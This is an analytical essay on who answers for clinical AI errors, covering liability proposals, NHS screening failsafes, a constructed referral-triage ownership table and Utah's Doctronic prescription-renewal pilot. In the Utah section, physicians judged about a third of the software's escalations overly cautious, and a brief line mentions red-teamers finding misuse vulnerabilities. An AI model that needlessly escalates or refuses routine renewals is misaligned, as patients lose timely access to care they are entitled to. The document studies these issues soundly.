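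*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect physicians from liability when AI they used as intended injures a patient. Unlike the British proposal, which gives the patient an extra defendant, this one would remove a defendant. The association also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance, and it wants hospitals and insurers to be responsible if they require doctors to use a product that then causes harm. If legislators passed only the protection for physicians, some patients would have nobody to sue.

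### What courts have decided

Courts have decided very little so far. The taskforce's statement is a careful prediction by respected lawyers, but Stevens & Bolton point out that it is not legally binding. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that US courts had not worked out whether a company whose AI renews prescriptions would be responsible for the AI's mistakes in the way a doctor would be, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet". The company says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, but a policy only determines who will pay if a claim succeeds.

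Bettelheim describes a wrongful-death claim in Alabama over a tool that screened people for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable, because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts follow this reasoning, a developer could protect itself with a contract clause that the patient presumably never saw. The reasoning makes less sense for software that loses a case or clears it automatically, because no doctor then makes a final decision.

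Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies bear responsibility for what their AI systems do. He was speaking about AI in general, so this doesn't contradict Mello. The Cigna ruling is also only partly relevant, because the judge was interpreting insurance plans at an early stage of a dispute over payment. Courts have not yet tested the EU's presumption of defect, or whether an English hospital's non-delegable duty covers a case that software drops without anyone seeing it.

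### What each kind of liability encourages

Liability also affects what people do before anyone is hurt. A clinician who expects to pay for the software's mistakes has good reason to check its output, but she can't retrain the model, hire a second reviewer or repair a queue. To protect herself, she might order an extra scan whenever the software flags something, agree with it whenever it recommends standard care, or, as Lawton and colleagues expect many clinicians to do, turn it off. Shielding her completely from liability would remove the pressure to protect herself in these ways, but also some of the legal pressure to check the output. She would still have a conscience and a professional regulator, which probably matter more to most doctors than the threat of a lawsuit.

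Lawton and colleagues would prefer to change what the software tells the doctor. Instead of recommending insulin, it could predict the patient's blood results and risk of a heart attack under each treatment, and leave the doctor and patient to choose. The doctor would then be answering for a decision she had really made. This could work well for a diabetes appointment, but it would not help a patient whose case never reaches a doctor.

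A developer who expects to be liable has a reason to test the software on unusual patients and fix faults quickly. The taskforce thinks a developer who issues safety updates may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care under English law, which could discourage updates. A&O Shearman think the greater risk of a claim after failing to update would probably outweigh that. A more serious worry is that a developer liable for wrongly cleared cases, but not for what happens in the exception queue, could make the software escalate far more patients. The software's error rate would fall, but the clinicians reading the queue would have less time for each case.

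The hospital is best placed to weigh those two risks because it chooses the software, usually has a say in the threshold and decides how many people review the queue. It can also compare the patients who entered a pathway with those who reached an outcome, which neither the supplier nor an individual doctor can easily do. Making the hospital liable first would give the patient one solvent defendant and spare him a dispute over source code. This is the most promising arrangement for a case that nobody saw, but it works only if the hospital can recover money from a supplier whose product was at fault. Otherwise the developer has little financial reason to improve the product. NHS Resolution advises trusts to require suppliers to hold adequate indemnity cover and to agree a clear route for recovering costs, and warns that a trust that agrees by contract to carry the risk itself could face additional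 liability.

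## How can a health service give every exception an owner?

A hospital that agrees to answer for every case must still decide who acts on each one, by when, and who takes over if that person doesn't. This is easiest to work out for a single tool. A hypothetical hospital receives 500 GP referrals each working day. Its software puts 400 on the ordinary waiting list without a clinician reading them and sends the other 100 to a clinician. Over 20 working days, the software processes 10,000 cases and auto-clears 8,000 of them, as in the earlier example.

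### A constructed design for referral triage

In this hospital, a triage coordinator, who is an administrator, watches the lists during opening hours. A triage clinician reads the referrals that the software defers. The table is an invented example, including its deadlines.

| Failure state | Detector | First owner | Deadline | Next owner if the deadline passes | Fallback | Closing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
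| The GP sent a referral but the hospital has no record of it | Daily match of GPs' sent lists against the hospital's received list | Referral secretary at the practice | Next working day | Duty GP | Resend it and phone the hospital | Hospital receipt in the patient's record |
| The software has a referral but returned no decision | Hourly list of undecided referrals | Triage coordinator | 2 hours | Operations manager | A clinician triages it by hand | The clinician's decision |
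| A deferred referral is waiting unread | Timer on the exception queue | Triage clinician | End of the working day | Clinical lead | A second clinician reads it | Decision with the reader's name and the time |
| A referral lacks information | Request from the software or the clinician | Triage coordinator | Next working day | Triage clinician | Phone the patient, and book urgently if doubt remains | The missing information and a new decision |
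| Another department has not accepted a transfer | Timer on the transfer | The clinician who sent it | End of the working day | Clinical leads of both departments | The sender books the patient | Acceptance by a staffed role |
| The patient has a priority but no appointment | Daily match of decisions against bookings | Booking supervisor | 1 working day if urgent, 5 if routine | Operations manager | Phone the patient and book by hand | A date the patient has confirmed |
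| The patient missed the appointment | Clinic list at closing time | Clinic nurse | Next working day | Clinic consultant | Phone the patient, then the GP | Attendance, or the patient's recorded refusal |
| The software wrongly cleared a serious case | Audit, repeat referral or later diagnosis | Audit clinician | Same day | Medical director | See the patient urgently and search for similar cases | The patient's assessment and the result of the search |
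| The totals do not match | Daily reconciliation | Operations manager | Next morning | Chief operating officer | Trace referrals by hand | Every missing patient found by name |

Most rows in the table have a single first owner because shared alerts in Houston were associated with worse follow-up. The table also needs an owner to keep it up to date, perhaps the hospital's Clinical Safety Officer.

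Deadlines for resolving exceptions have to be based on the illness. *Learning from screening incidents*, guidance for English screening services, gives the example of a pregnant woman who misses her 20-week scan. Her next appointment is at 24 weeks, but the screening window closes after 23 weeks. If the clinic waits until that appointment to ask about the missed scan, it will be too late to screen her. A safe deadline is the last date on which action would still help, minus the time the remaining steps take.

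### Who holds a case while it moves

Suppose a GP refers a man who is hoarse and losing weight, and the software sends the referral to the ear, nose and throat department. The triage clinician there thinks he needs a gastroenterologist. Under the rule in the table, she keeps the case until somebody in a staffed role at gastroenterology accepts it. An automatic delivery receipt doesn't count, because it shows only that one computer reached another. If gastroenterology has closed for the weekend, nobody there can accept the case, so she has to keep it or hand it to an on-call doctor.

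England's newborn screening programme has rules much like this. Midwives take a few drops of blood from a baby's heel, and a laboratory tests it for rare serious conditions. A national system, the Newborn Blood Spot Failsafe Solution (NBSFS), tracks whether each baby has had the test. When a baby moves, *NBSFS operational level agreements for maternity users* requires the first maternity unit to transfer the record, normally on the day it notices the need. The second unit should normally accept or reject the record the day it appears, and must explain any rejection. Each unit's lead gets a weekly report with the number of records still being transferred into and out of the unit.

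The same document requires a competent substitute to check the system when the regular user is away, and a successor to take over when that user leaves. Disputes escalate in steps from the screening coordinator to the national programme. One gap remains because "daily" means Monday to Friday, excluding bank holidays, so a record that first appears on Good Friday could wait until Tuesday.

Sometimes a health visitor, a nurse who sees young children at home, takes over the test for an older baby. Health visitors have no access to NBSFS, so the midwife must leave the record on her tracking page until the baby has been screened. This is a sensible way to hand over work to someone outside the system.

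### Counting patients in and out

Timers and transfer rules apply only to cases that somebody can see. To find the others, the hospital compares totals:

cases received = cases completed + open cases with an owner

Suppose the invented hospital has received 10,000 referrals. It has completed 7,150, meaning that the patient was seen, declined or reached some other recorded outcome. Another 2,846 are open and have an owner. That makes 9,996, so four referrals are unaccounted for. Each of the four is now an exception, even though no alarm has gone off and no patient has complained.

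The hospital should match names or NHS numbers as well as totals, because a referral entered twice would offset one that had vanished. It also needs a list of referrals from a source other than the triage software, because a referral that never reached the software would be missing from both totals. The table therefore starts with the GPs' own lists.

The hospital has to define "completed" by what has happened to the patient. If it counted a referral as complete once the software had cleared it, 8,000 people would drop out of the calculation before anyone had seen them.

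### How NHS screening does it

Screening programmes have done this kind of reconciliation for years. The guidance *Abdominal aortic aneurysm screening* describes a failsafe as a "closed loop". An event such as a birth opens the loop, a recorded outcome closes it, and a separate check finds any loop that has stayed open too long.

For newborn babies, according to the *NBSFS user guide*, the loop works as follows:

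1. The midwife's birth notification creates an NHS number, and NBSFS creates a record from it.
2. NBSFS assigns the record to a maternity site, using the mother's postcode or GP.
3. A midwife takes the blood, usually on day 5, and the laboratory uploads the outcome.
4. If the laboratory has received no card by day 12, or needs a repeat, the record appears in amber on the site's tracking page.
5. If the problem remains on day 17, the record turns red.

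Designated staff at each site check the page every working day. If the postcode, GP code and hospital are all wrong, the company that runs NBSFS assigns the record to a site, which must accept or reject it. The software in Spokane also had cases it could not deliver, but nobody asked hospital staff to take them.

Other programmes compare different lists.

| Programme | People who should have an outcome | What staff compare them with | Who checks |
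|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn blood spot | Babies with a birth notification | Laboratory results | Maternity staff, each working day |
| Cervical | Women the laboratory has referred | Clinic attendance and biopsy results | The laboratory, after 6 weeks or about 3 months |
| Abdominal aortic aneurysm | Men referred for treatment of a large aneurysm | Receipts, appointments and assessments | The local screening coordinator |
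| Breast | Women eligible for screening | Women invited | Breast screening services, each month |

The breast check is the monthly "failsafe batch" in NHS England's *NHS Breast Screening Programme* (2019). The cervical rules, in *Cervical screening* (updated 2024), are more elaborate. The laboratory refers women with certain results straight to a colposcopy clinic, where a specialist examines the cervix. Each day the clinic confirms which referrals have arrived, and both sides also confirm when there were none, which distinguishes a day without referrals from a broken link between them.

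The laboratory writes to the clinic if it has no outcome after six weeks for the results most suggestive of cancer, or normally after three months for others. Depending on the clinic's answer, it then writes to the GP. If a woman never attends, the laboratory keeps its enquiry open for at least six months and then sends the GP a closure letter. Any further action is up to the GP. This is weaker than the transfer rule in the constructed design because the guidance requires a letter but doesn't require the GP to accept the transfer. As a backstop, the national system puts the woman back on its invitation list within 12 months of her result.

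The aneurysm programme, which looks for a dangerous swelling in the body's main artery, also plans for scans that fail. If the first scan doesn't show the artery, staff book a second, and if that fails too, they refer the man to a hospital imaging department. An alert flags any man whose referral has no recorded outcome. Patients in Thailand whose eye photographs couldn't be graded needed a similar system.

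### What the failsafes have missed

*Newborn blood spot screening*, a collection of real incidents published for services to learn from, describes the case of a baby it calls Russell. He moved to a specialist neonatal unit on day 5, the day his blood test was due, and each unit left the test to the other. An administrator at the second unit was supposed to check every working day that all its babies were on its list, but was on leave, and nobody had arranged cover.

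NBSFS flagged him at the first unit on day 12. Staff took blood the next day, the result came on day 16, and a specialist saw him on day 17. He had an underactive thyroid and started treatment on day 18. The failsafe found him, but too late to meet the national standard, which requires such babies to enter care by day 14. The staff did not work slowly, but at their pace the flag would have had to appear by day 9 to meet the standard.

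In another case the flag appeared, but staff ignored it because they believed the sample was in the post. A third baby needed a second repeat test that nobody followed up until day 53. Staff took the sample on day 60, too late to test reliably for cystic fibrosis. A fourth baby had been correctly diagnosed and treated when her mother received a letter saying that all nine results were normal, because someone had recorded one result wrongly. Checking that every family had received a letter would not have caught this error.

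A status can also switch off a check. If a user marks a baby as "out of England", NBSFS stops flagging the record even if nobody has done the test. The guide therefore restricts the status to babies who are no longer the English programme's responsibility.

The most serious limit is that checking a list cannot find people who were never on it. Women who had chest radiotherapy for Hodgkin lymphoma when young have a much higher risk of breast cancer and should have yearly MRI scans, but the screening programme relied on someone referring them. In 2024, NHS England told hospitals in *Referrals into the very high risk breast screening programme* that 1,487 eligible women needed to join the programme. A separate group that keeps data on radiotherapy patients had found the gap through an audit. GPs could not have referred the women themselves, because the programme accepts referrals only from that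 group or from an oncologist.

There has been little formal evaluation of how well the English failsafes work. Public Health England's *Newborn blood spot failsafe reports show more maternity units are screening babies* (2017) reported better timeliness, but the agency was describing its own programme. Its *Valuable feedback from newborn blood spot failsafe solution (NBSFS) survey* (2021) collected 100 users' views, which can show whether staff find the system workable but not how many missed tests it prevents. For sickle cell disease, another condition in the newborn test, *Newborn Screening for Sickle Cell Disease in Europe* cites a follow-up of 1,313 English babies who had screened positive. They entered care reasonably promptly, but the programme did not meet its own standards.

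The best figures come from Bavaria, where one public centre matches births with laboratory records and follows up every positive result. If no follow-up information arrives within a day of a strongly positive result, or two weeks of a borderline one, staff contact the laboratory, the specialist or the parents, and can ask the local health authority to visit. *A 25-Year Retrospective on Bavaria’s Newborn Screening Programme* (Nennstiel, Brockow and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programme screened 2.85 million babies and led to early treatment for 2,500. The researchers credit tracking with the timely diagnosis of 122 newborns, and only 54 positive results were never resolved. Several of the researchers work at the centre, and there was no comparison group, so some of the 122 might have been diagnosed in time anyway. Even if only half would have been missed, the result is worthwhile because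 these conditions can disable or kill a child. Tracking depends on parents agreeing to share their data.

### Checking the cases nobody reads

Reconciliation doesn't catch a patient whom the software wrongly cleared, because he is on a waiting list and has an owner. Someone has to read cleared referrals to find him.

Suppose a clinician reads a random 10% of the 8,000 cleared cases, or 800 a month. If 12 of the 8,000 are serious, she should expect to find 1.2 on average. Each serious case has a 0.9 chance of being outside her sample, so she would find none in about 28% of months (0.9¹²). The audit would then be clean while 12 seriously ill people waited for routine appointments.

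An audit that finds no missed serious cases doesn't rule out a much higher miss rate. When none are found, a common shortcut called the rule of three puts the highest plausible rate, at 95% confidence, at 3 divided by the sample size. For a sample of 800, that is 0.375%, or about 30 in 8,000 cleared cases. The software in this example sends 188 serious cases to clinicians, so if it missed another 30, it would be clearing about 14% of all seriously ill patients.

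Results from several months without a miss can be combined if the software and the patients have stayed much the same. Six such months, with 4,800 cases in total, would lower the upper limit on the miss rate to about 5 in 8,000. The count has to restart with each new version of the software.

Targeted sampling finds more patients for the same effort. The clinician could read the cleared cases in which the software was least confident, and those of patients who have had cancer before or whose GP has written twice. If half of the 12 serious cases were among the 800 she chose, she would find six instead of about one. But she couldn't use that figure to estimate the total, and she would miss patients whom the software cleared confidently for a reason nobody had thought of.

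She could split her time between the 400 most suspicious cases and a random 400 of the other 7,600. If the random 400 included no serious cases, there could still be up to 57 among those 7,600. For a new tool, the hospital should probably start with a large random sample, because it doesn't yet know what the software's mistakes look like. It can move towards targeted sampling once it knows.

Neither kind of sampling will find a case where the referral letter left out the important fact, as the skin patient's second request did. The third method links all 8,000 patients to later records of cancer diagnoses, emergency admissions and deaths. This covers everyone and takes little clinical time, but the results come months later. Some of the illnesses will have started after the referral, so a clinician has to review each match.

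Linkage also needs complete records. Nennstiel and colleagues searched data from specialist centres and school entry examinations for children whom screening had missed, but they could not calculate the programme's sensitivity because the information was too incomplete and the diseases too rare. A hospital with one triage tool will have fewer patients than a screening programme and may lose track of those who move away, so it would do better to pool its results with other hospitals that use the same tool.

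### Queue limits, stop rules and outages

The limit on an exception queue is the number of cases staff can clear before the deadline. If the triage clinician reads 20 referrals an hour and has two hours left, she can finish 40. If 60 are unread, 20 will miss the end-of-day deadline, but the coordinator can see this two hours ahead and call a second clinician.

A stop rule states in advance what will make the hospital switch off automatic clearance, and who may do it. The trigger is hard to choose. Suppose the rule is to stop whenever a monthly audit of 800 finds two or more serious cases. With the usual 12 among the 8,000, chance alone would trigger a stop in about 34% of months. If the software deteriorated and cleared 24, the rule would still miss the problem in about 29% of months. It would be better to judge the overall rate over several months, and to act on a single case if it suggests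 a fault that could affect others. If the software has ignored the second page of one letter, staff should stop automatic clearance of two-page letters that day.

Stopping clearance also requires staff, because switching it off altogether would give clinicians 400 more referrals to read each day. At three minutes each, that is 20 hours of work, or four more clinicians on five-hour shifts. A hospital that has already cut those posts will be reluctant to use its stop rule, even if its policy allows it. It could at least arrange to stop clearance for one specialty at a time.

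The *NBSFS user guide* offers a good model for outages. If the system fails, maternity staff compile their own list of babies from the birth register, including home births and admissions to the neonatal unit. They do the same if NBSFS seems to be working but no new births are appearing, which could mean it has failed silently. When it recovers, they check that every baby on their list is in the system and, later, that each has a result. A referral office could use GPs' lists of sent referrals in the same way. Patients may still be missing from the system after it restarts, so the outage is over for them only when the two lists match.

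### Reviewing what went wrong

After an incident, a review should establish which check failed and whether other patients are in the same position. In the radiotherapy case, NHS England checked each woman's record, wrote to those affected and asked services to offer follow-up within three months. Hospitals then had to review the cases of women who had developed breast cancer, starting with those still alive, and try to contact the families of those who had died. NHS England also began checking women treated after 2003, whom the original exercise had not covered.

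Local reviews can miss a fault that affects many hospitals. *Managing safety incidents in NHS screening programmes* therefore asks services to keep reporting possible screening incidents to the national quality assurance service and to commissioners, even though a new framework for learning from incidents has applied to their own reviews since April 2024. Users of a triage tool need a similar way to report faults beyond their own hospital, since a fault in one hospital's copy is probably present in the others.

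### Owners for the software as well as the patient

The constructed table gives each patient an owner, but it doesn't show who chose the software, who tested it on local patients or who must correct it. Agyei, who works at a teaching hospital in Ghana, proposes a framework for answering those questions. It identifies who is responsible for a clinical AI system at each stage, from design and purchase to monitoring and correction. It also covers how to investigate incidents, what to tell patients and how they can seek redress.

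The proposal is based on documented cases, including IBM's Watson for Oncology, the Epic Sepsis Model and an algorithm that disadvantaged Black patients by using the cost of care to measure risk. The last case particularly supports the lifecycle approach, because a clinician following up individual patients would have been unlikely to notice that the software was measuring the wrong thing, while someone responsible for questioning the design might have. The proposal is also strong in including redress for patients, since a hospital can investigate an incident thoroughly without telling the family anything.

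Agyei's article is a single-author perspective piece that describes itself as a governance proposal, not a statement of existing law. Past failures can show that nobody had a particular duty, but they can't show that assigning it would have prevented the harm. A hospital would also have to turn responsibilities for a system into deadlines for acting on individual patients' cases. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* is more specific about documentation. It would allow deployment only after a document had identified who handles local validation, monitoring, incident review and training, and who has authority to suspend the software. A triage coordinator who needed the software switched off could use the document to find the right person, but that person would also have to be reachable.

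### Scapegoats, extra work and thin evidence

Staff may reasonably fear that naming an owner mainly tells the hospital whom to blame. In Baby Russell's case, the NBSFS agreements meant that the manager should have had a substitute ready for the administrator who was on leave. The administrator would have been easy to blame, but the manager had the power to arrange cover and so had the duty to do it. A fair design likewise holds people responsible only for what they have the power to do. An owner can reject a case she can't handle, and she isn't held responsible for a case that never reached her. A missed deadline is treated first as a possible sign of a staffing problem.

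*Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* assigns duties by institutional role, so the manufacturer, the hospital and the regulator have different obligations when the same warning sign appears.

None of this stops a bad manager from blaming a nurse. Leaving the owner unnamed doesn't protect the nurse either, because people then argue about responsibility after a patient is harmed. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review of hospital AI, describes a study in which radiologists were responsible for diagnosing blood clots in the lungs, but it remained unclear who was accountable for 12 missed diagnoses.

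These checks add work. The 10% audit alone takes 40 hours a month, or two hours a day. In this example the software saves about 20 hours of reading a day, so the audit uses up a tenth of the saving. Investigating false alarms also takes time. A screened baby can stay on the NBSFS tracking page because someone wrote the mother's NHS number on the card, and staff who see many such records may start to assume that the next one is also a clerical error. *Cervical screening* limits duplication by assigning some checks to only one organisation. For example, the national system sends reminders to women who need an early repeat test, and under the guidance laboratories need no failsafe of their own. If a hospital doesn't have enough staff time for the checks even after removing duplicates, the supplier's estimate of the savings was too high.

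The objection about evidence is the hardest to answer. Failsafes are easier to run in screening than in referral triage, because a screening programme usually knows who should be tested and the test has few possible results. A referral can concern almost any illness, and staff may disagree about what would count as a safe outcome. The case for reconciliation is still fairly strong, since reconciliation depends mostly on counting and has found babies who would otherwise have been missed. The deadlines, the order of owners and the stop rules in the constructed table are guesses that a hospital would have to test. Before buying any software, it could begin by counting the patients among last year's referrals who have neither an outcome nor an owner.

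## What has Utah's automated prescription pilot shown about planning for exceptions?

In January 2026 Utah announced that software from the telehealth company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for state residents, with a physician checking every renewal at first. A 2024 state law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily suspend particular rules so that companies can test AI products. The service is working, and the state has published its contract with Doctronic, which sets out the exceptions the parties planned for and whom they made responsible.

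### What the software may do, and when it must stop

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed contract, despite the word "Draft" in its title. The Office, Doctronic and the Division of Professional Licensing, which regulates doctors and other professionals, had all signed it by 24 October 2025. The contract runs for 12 months, and the Office can extend it once by up to another 12.

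The software can renew 192 listed drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has prescribed them before. Most are common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, but the original list also included drugs that prevent blood clots and flecainide, which controls abnormal heart rhythms. The software is not allowed to start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle said in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that the company also excluded all injectable drugs for safety reasons.

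A patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national pharmacy database, and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and blood tests. It must escalate the request to a physician if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the information conflicts, if there are signs that the drug is causing a complication, or if the case is too complex or falls outside clinical guidelines. The patient can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

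If the software can't read the prescription or match the name on the bottle to the patient, it displays a message that it can't help and gives an email address for technical support, so the exception doesn't go to anyone with clinical training. This could happen to a woman who recently married and changed her name. If she has two blood pressure tablets left, her problem is medical as well as technical. She could still ask for a physician, but only if she realises she has that option.

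### How many renewals a physician reviews

Physician review decreases in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the software has acted on it |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

The contract specifies 250 patients in total for phase one, but Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, reported 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. The contract's drug list has nine classes, so the reported figure would have required 2,250 reviews. Under the contract, phase one covers an average of only about 1.3 patients per drug. Some patients will renew several drugs, but popular drugs will probably account for most requests, and a rarely used drug could reach phase two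 without a physician having reviewed any of its renewals.

It is also unclear how many cases will be reviewed in phase two. The contract requires a review of every case, whereas Fierce Healthcare reported that the company would check 10%. The parties may have changed the plan, since the Office's director can amend it in writing, but a state letter from April 2026 still describes review soon after each prescription in phase two and random sampling only in phase three.

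The contract lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the software, but sets no pass mark. The Office can end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but no result requires it to do so. The contract also has no plan for patients who are waiting for a renewal when the pilot ends.

Doctronic must send the Office a monthly report covering renewals, refusals, physicians' agreement with both, and complaints. It must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". Physicians are due to review clinical outcomes once a year, but only in phase three, so the first review is very unlikely to happen within the original 12 months.

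### What the state agreed not to enforce

The Division promised not to act against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions without a licence, as long as the company keeps to the contract. It also promised not to discipline clinicians for unprofessional conduct if they only served as the named prescriber and had no direct contact with the patient. A prescription can therefore carry the name of a clinician who does not answer to the regulator for it. The wording doesn't make clear whether this promise covers a physician who reviews a renewal in phase one, since she has arguably done more than serve as the named prescriber.

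Patients keep their legal rights, and the contract makes Doctronic "fully responsible" for monitoring and running the service. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the company had malpractice insurance that held the software to the same standard as a physician, but the contract doesn't require such insurance.

In May 2026 the Office found that Doctronic's terms of service undercut those rights. Under the terms, the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and each claim was limited to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). The Office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals made under the pilot. It was right to do so, but the software had already been in use for about five months. Stanford law professor Michelle Mello had also criticised the contract as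 unclear about Doctronic's accountability for prescribing errors, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

### The first five months

The state published results in May. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%, for example because the patient needed new blood tests. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information about the rest. They judged 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. These results work out roughly as follows for every 100 requests:

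| What the software did | What the physician thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | Renewal was appropriate | 66 |
| Recommended renewal | More information was needed | 6 |
| Escalated | Escalation was appropriate | 19 |
| Escalated | Escalation was overly cautious | 9 |

In a fully automated service, the six patients in the second row would have received their drugs before any physician asked a question.

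A higher figure of 97% is also in circulation. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of all cases at least one of them thought the renewal appropriate. The second physician must therefore have judged the renewal appropriate in about two-thirds of the disputed cases. Some of these disputes were probably ordinary differences of opinion between doctors. But the 91% figure is fairer to quote, because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had not approved, which could only raise the agreement rate. Some of the approved renewals might also have drawn an objection from a second physician.

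Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases. Fierce Healthcare described the sample as small, but neither it nor TechTarget gave the number of cases, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months. If the 250-patient limit still applied, fewer than 250 patients had gone through the pilot by then, though the state may have extended phase one.

The 250 patients are too few to rule out rare harm. Even if none was seriously harmed, the rule of three would allow a true rate of serious harm of up to about one in 83. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its software and its clinicians as carrying a "minor-to-moderate risk" at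 worst. An outside team that tried to misuse the software found potential vulnerabilities, though the Office thought harm to typical users unlikely. The Office also acknowledged it had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

The physicians also judged each renewal on the information that the software had gathered, so if that information was wrong, both could make the same mistake and still agree. Doctronic's proposal cited an earlier study in which its software's treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 cases. That study adds little here because it covered urgent care visits, not renewals, and both of the company's founders were among its authors.

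The results also leave out what happened to patients after the software escalated their cases. A physician can judge an escalation appropriate even if the patient never gets an appointment and runs out of tablets.

Adam Oskowitz, the other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. That would help the nine patients in the last row of the table if the software could tell them from the 19 above. The state, however, describes overcaution in a new system as "appropriate and welcome" in its data sheet. If Doctronic does change the software to approve more requests, the contract doesn't require the count of 250 patients to restart.

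### Doctors object, and the state replies

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Eleven of its 14 members signed the request. They had learned of the agreement only once the software was in use, although the contract provided for sharing results with the board. They argued that each refill is a chance to adjust a dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works, and that without these checks a patient could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

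In a joint letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians wrote that a refill request can be when somebody notices that an illness is getting worse. The college also argued that agreement rates alone do not establish that a tool is safe to use independently across real patient populations. That is a fair reading of the five-month figures, because physicians produced them while they could still stop a bad renewal.

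The state refused to suspend the pilot. The directors of the Office and the Division replied the next day, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), that a physician was reviewing every renewal, so the service already met the normal standard of care. Several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and the Office had adopted many of their changes. The directors invited the board to look at the results with them. They also reminded the board that its role is to advise the department and that it should have written its letter in a public meeting.

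This answers the request for immediate suspension well, because physicians were checking every case, but it is a weaker answer to the objection about later phases, in which patients would get their drugs before or without any physician review. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), carrying an Associated Press report, said in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon and that the five AI specialists overseeing the programme included no doctors.

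### Should the software see the patient's medical record?

The Office's May memorandum took up the critics' strongest practical objection. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy has supplied. A full medical record may also show blood tests, new diagnoses and a hospital's decision to stop a drug. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three options:

- renew only if Doctronic can retrieve the patient's record, or if she agrees to a free video appointment on her first or second visit to the service
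- recommend both to her, but renew even if she declines, and record why she did
- leave the pilot as it was

It chose the second. Its best argument was that a strict rule might shut out the people whom the pilot could help most, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, by one estimate it cited. The memorandum also pointed out that many renewals already happen with little information. A Utah pharmacist can supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission, and doctors covering for colleagues often approve refills after a brief look.

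The Office acknowledged that these comparisons are weak. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. Past test results also matter most in long-term illness, which the pilot mainly covers.

The Office also argued that records would add little safety because the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. This is harder to accept, because the same memorandum proposed requiring recent blood tests for several drugs still on the list. Patients taking apixaban or rivaroxaban, which prevent clots, would get an initial 30-day supply, see a physician at about 90 days to have their kidney function checked, and need current test results on file before further renewals. Chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would also need a blood test. These precautions are sensible, but they suggest that the original list was drawn up less cautiously than the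 Office had assumed. The Office also wanted flecainide removed from the list. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported in November that the state had dropped two drugs, but did not name them.

### A request that the software escalates

Suppose a woman asks to renew her 10 mg lisinopril tablets for high blood pressure. Her doctor doubled the dose in the spring, but she has photographed an old bottle. Surescripts shows the newer prescription, so the software has to escalate her request to a provider licensed in Utah. Up to this point the plan has worked, because the software has caught a mistake she hadn't noticed.

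The contract is much vaguer about the next step. Doctronic has to supply the physician, but nobody has named the person or role that takes the case. Urgent cases should get "immediate physician attention", but hers isn't urgent. Other cases have no deadline, and nobody is assigned to take over if the first person does nothing.

ABC News reported that the chatbot transfers such patients to a doctor at Doctronic's telehealth service. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* advertises video visits for $39, whereas Becker's Hospital Review put the price of an automated renewal at $4. The contract doesn't make clear whether a patient whom the software escalates has to pay the higher price. If she does, she might close the page and put off the renewal.

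Doctronic could then count her as an appropriate escalation in its figures. Nobody is required to find out whether she got her tablets or to tell her own doctor that she asked for the wrong dose. The quarterly analysis of escalated cases might show that patients like her are being lost to follow-up, but it begins only in phase three, which would be too late for many of them.

Closing the gap would take little effort. Each morning, a named Doctronic physician could receive a list of patients whose requests the software had escalated and who had neither a prescription nor a recorded decision to go elsewhere. If the list also included patients the software had sent to technical support, it would cover the woman with the new surname.

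### A renewal that should not have happened

Suppose that a hospital finds kidney disease in a man who takes naproxen, a painkiller that can worsen the disease, and tells him to stop taking it. Naproxen is on Doctronic's list. Two months later his back hurts, and he asks for a renewal. Surescripts shows no newer prescription, because the hospital stopped the drug without replacing it. He answers the software's question about recent illness by mentioning an infection but not his kidney disease.

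In phase one, a Doctronic physician would have to approve the renewal. She might ask for a blood test first, or she might simply approve it, since she would be reading the same answers as the software. In phase three, the software would send the renewal straight to the pharmacy, where the pharmacist could query it but would have no obvious reason to. Physicians would review only a 5% to 10% sample of renewals, so there is at least a 90% chance that none would ever review this one. Doctronic's automated monitoring would check the conversation, but it wouldn't have the hospital's diagnosis either.

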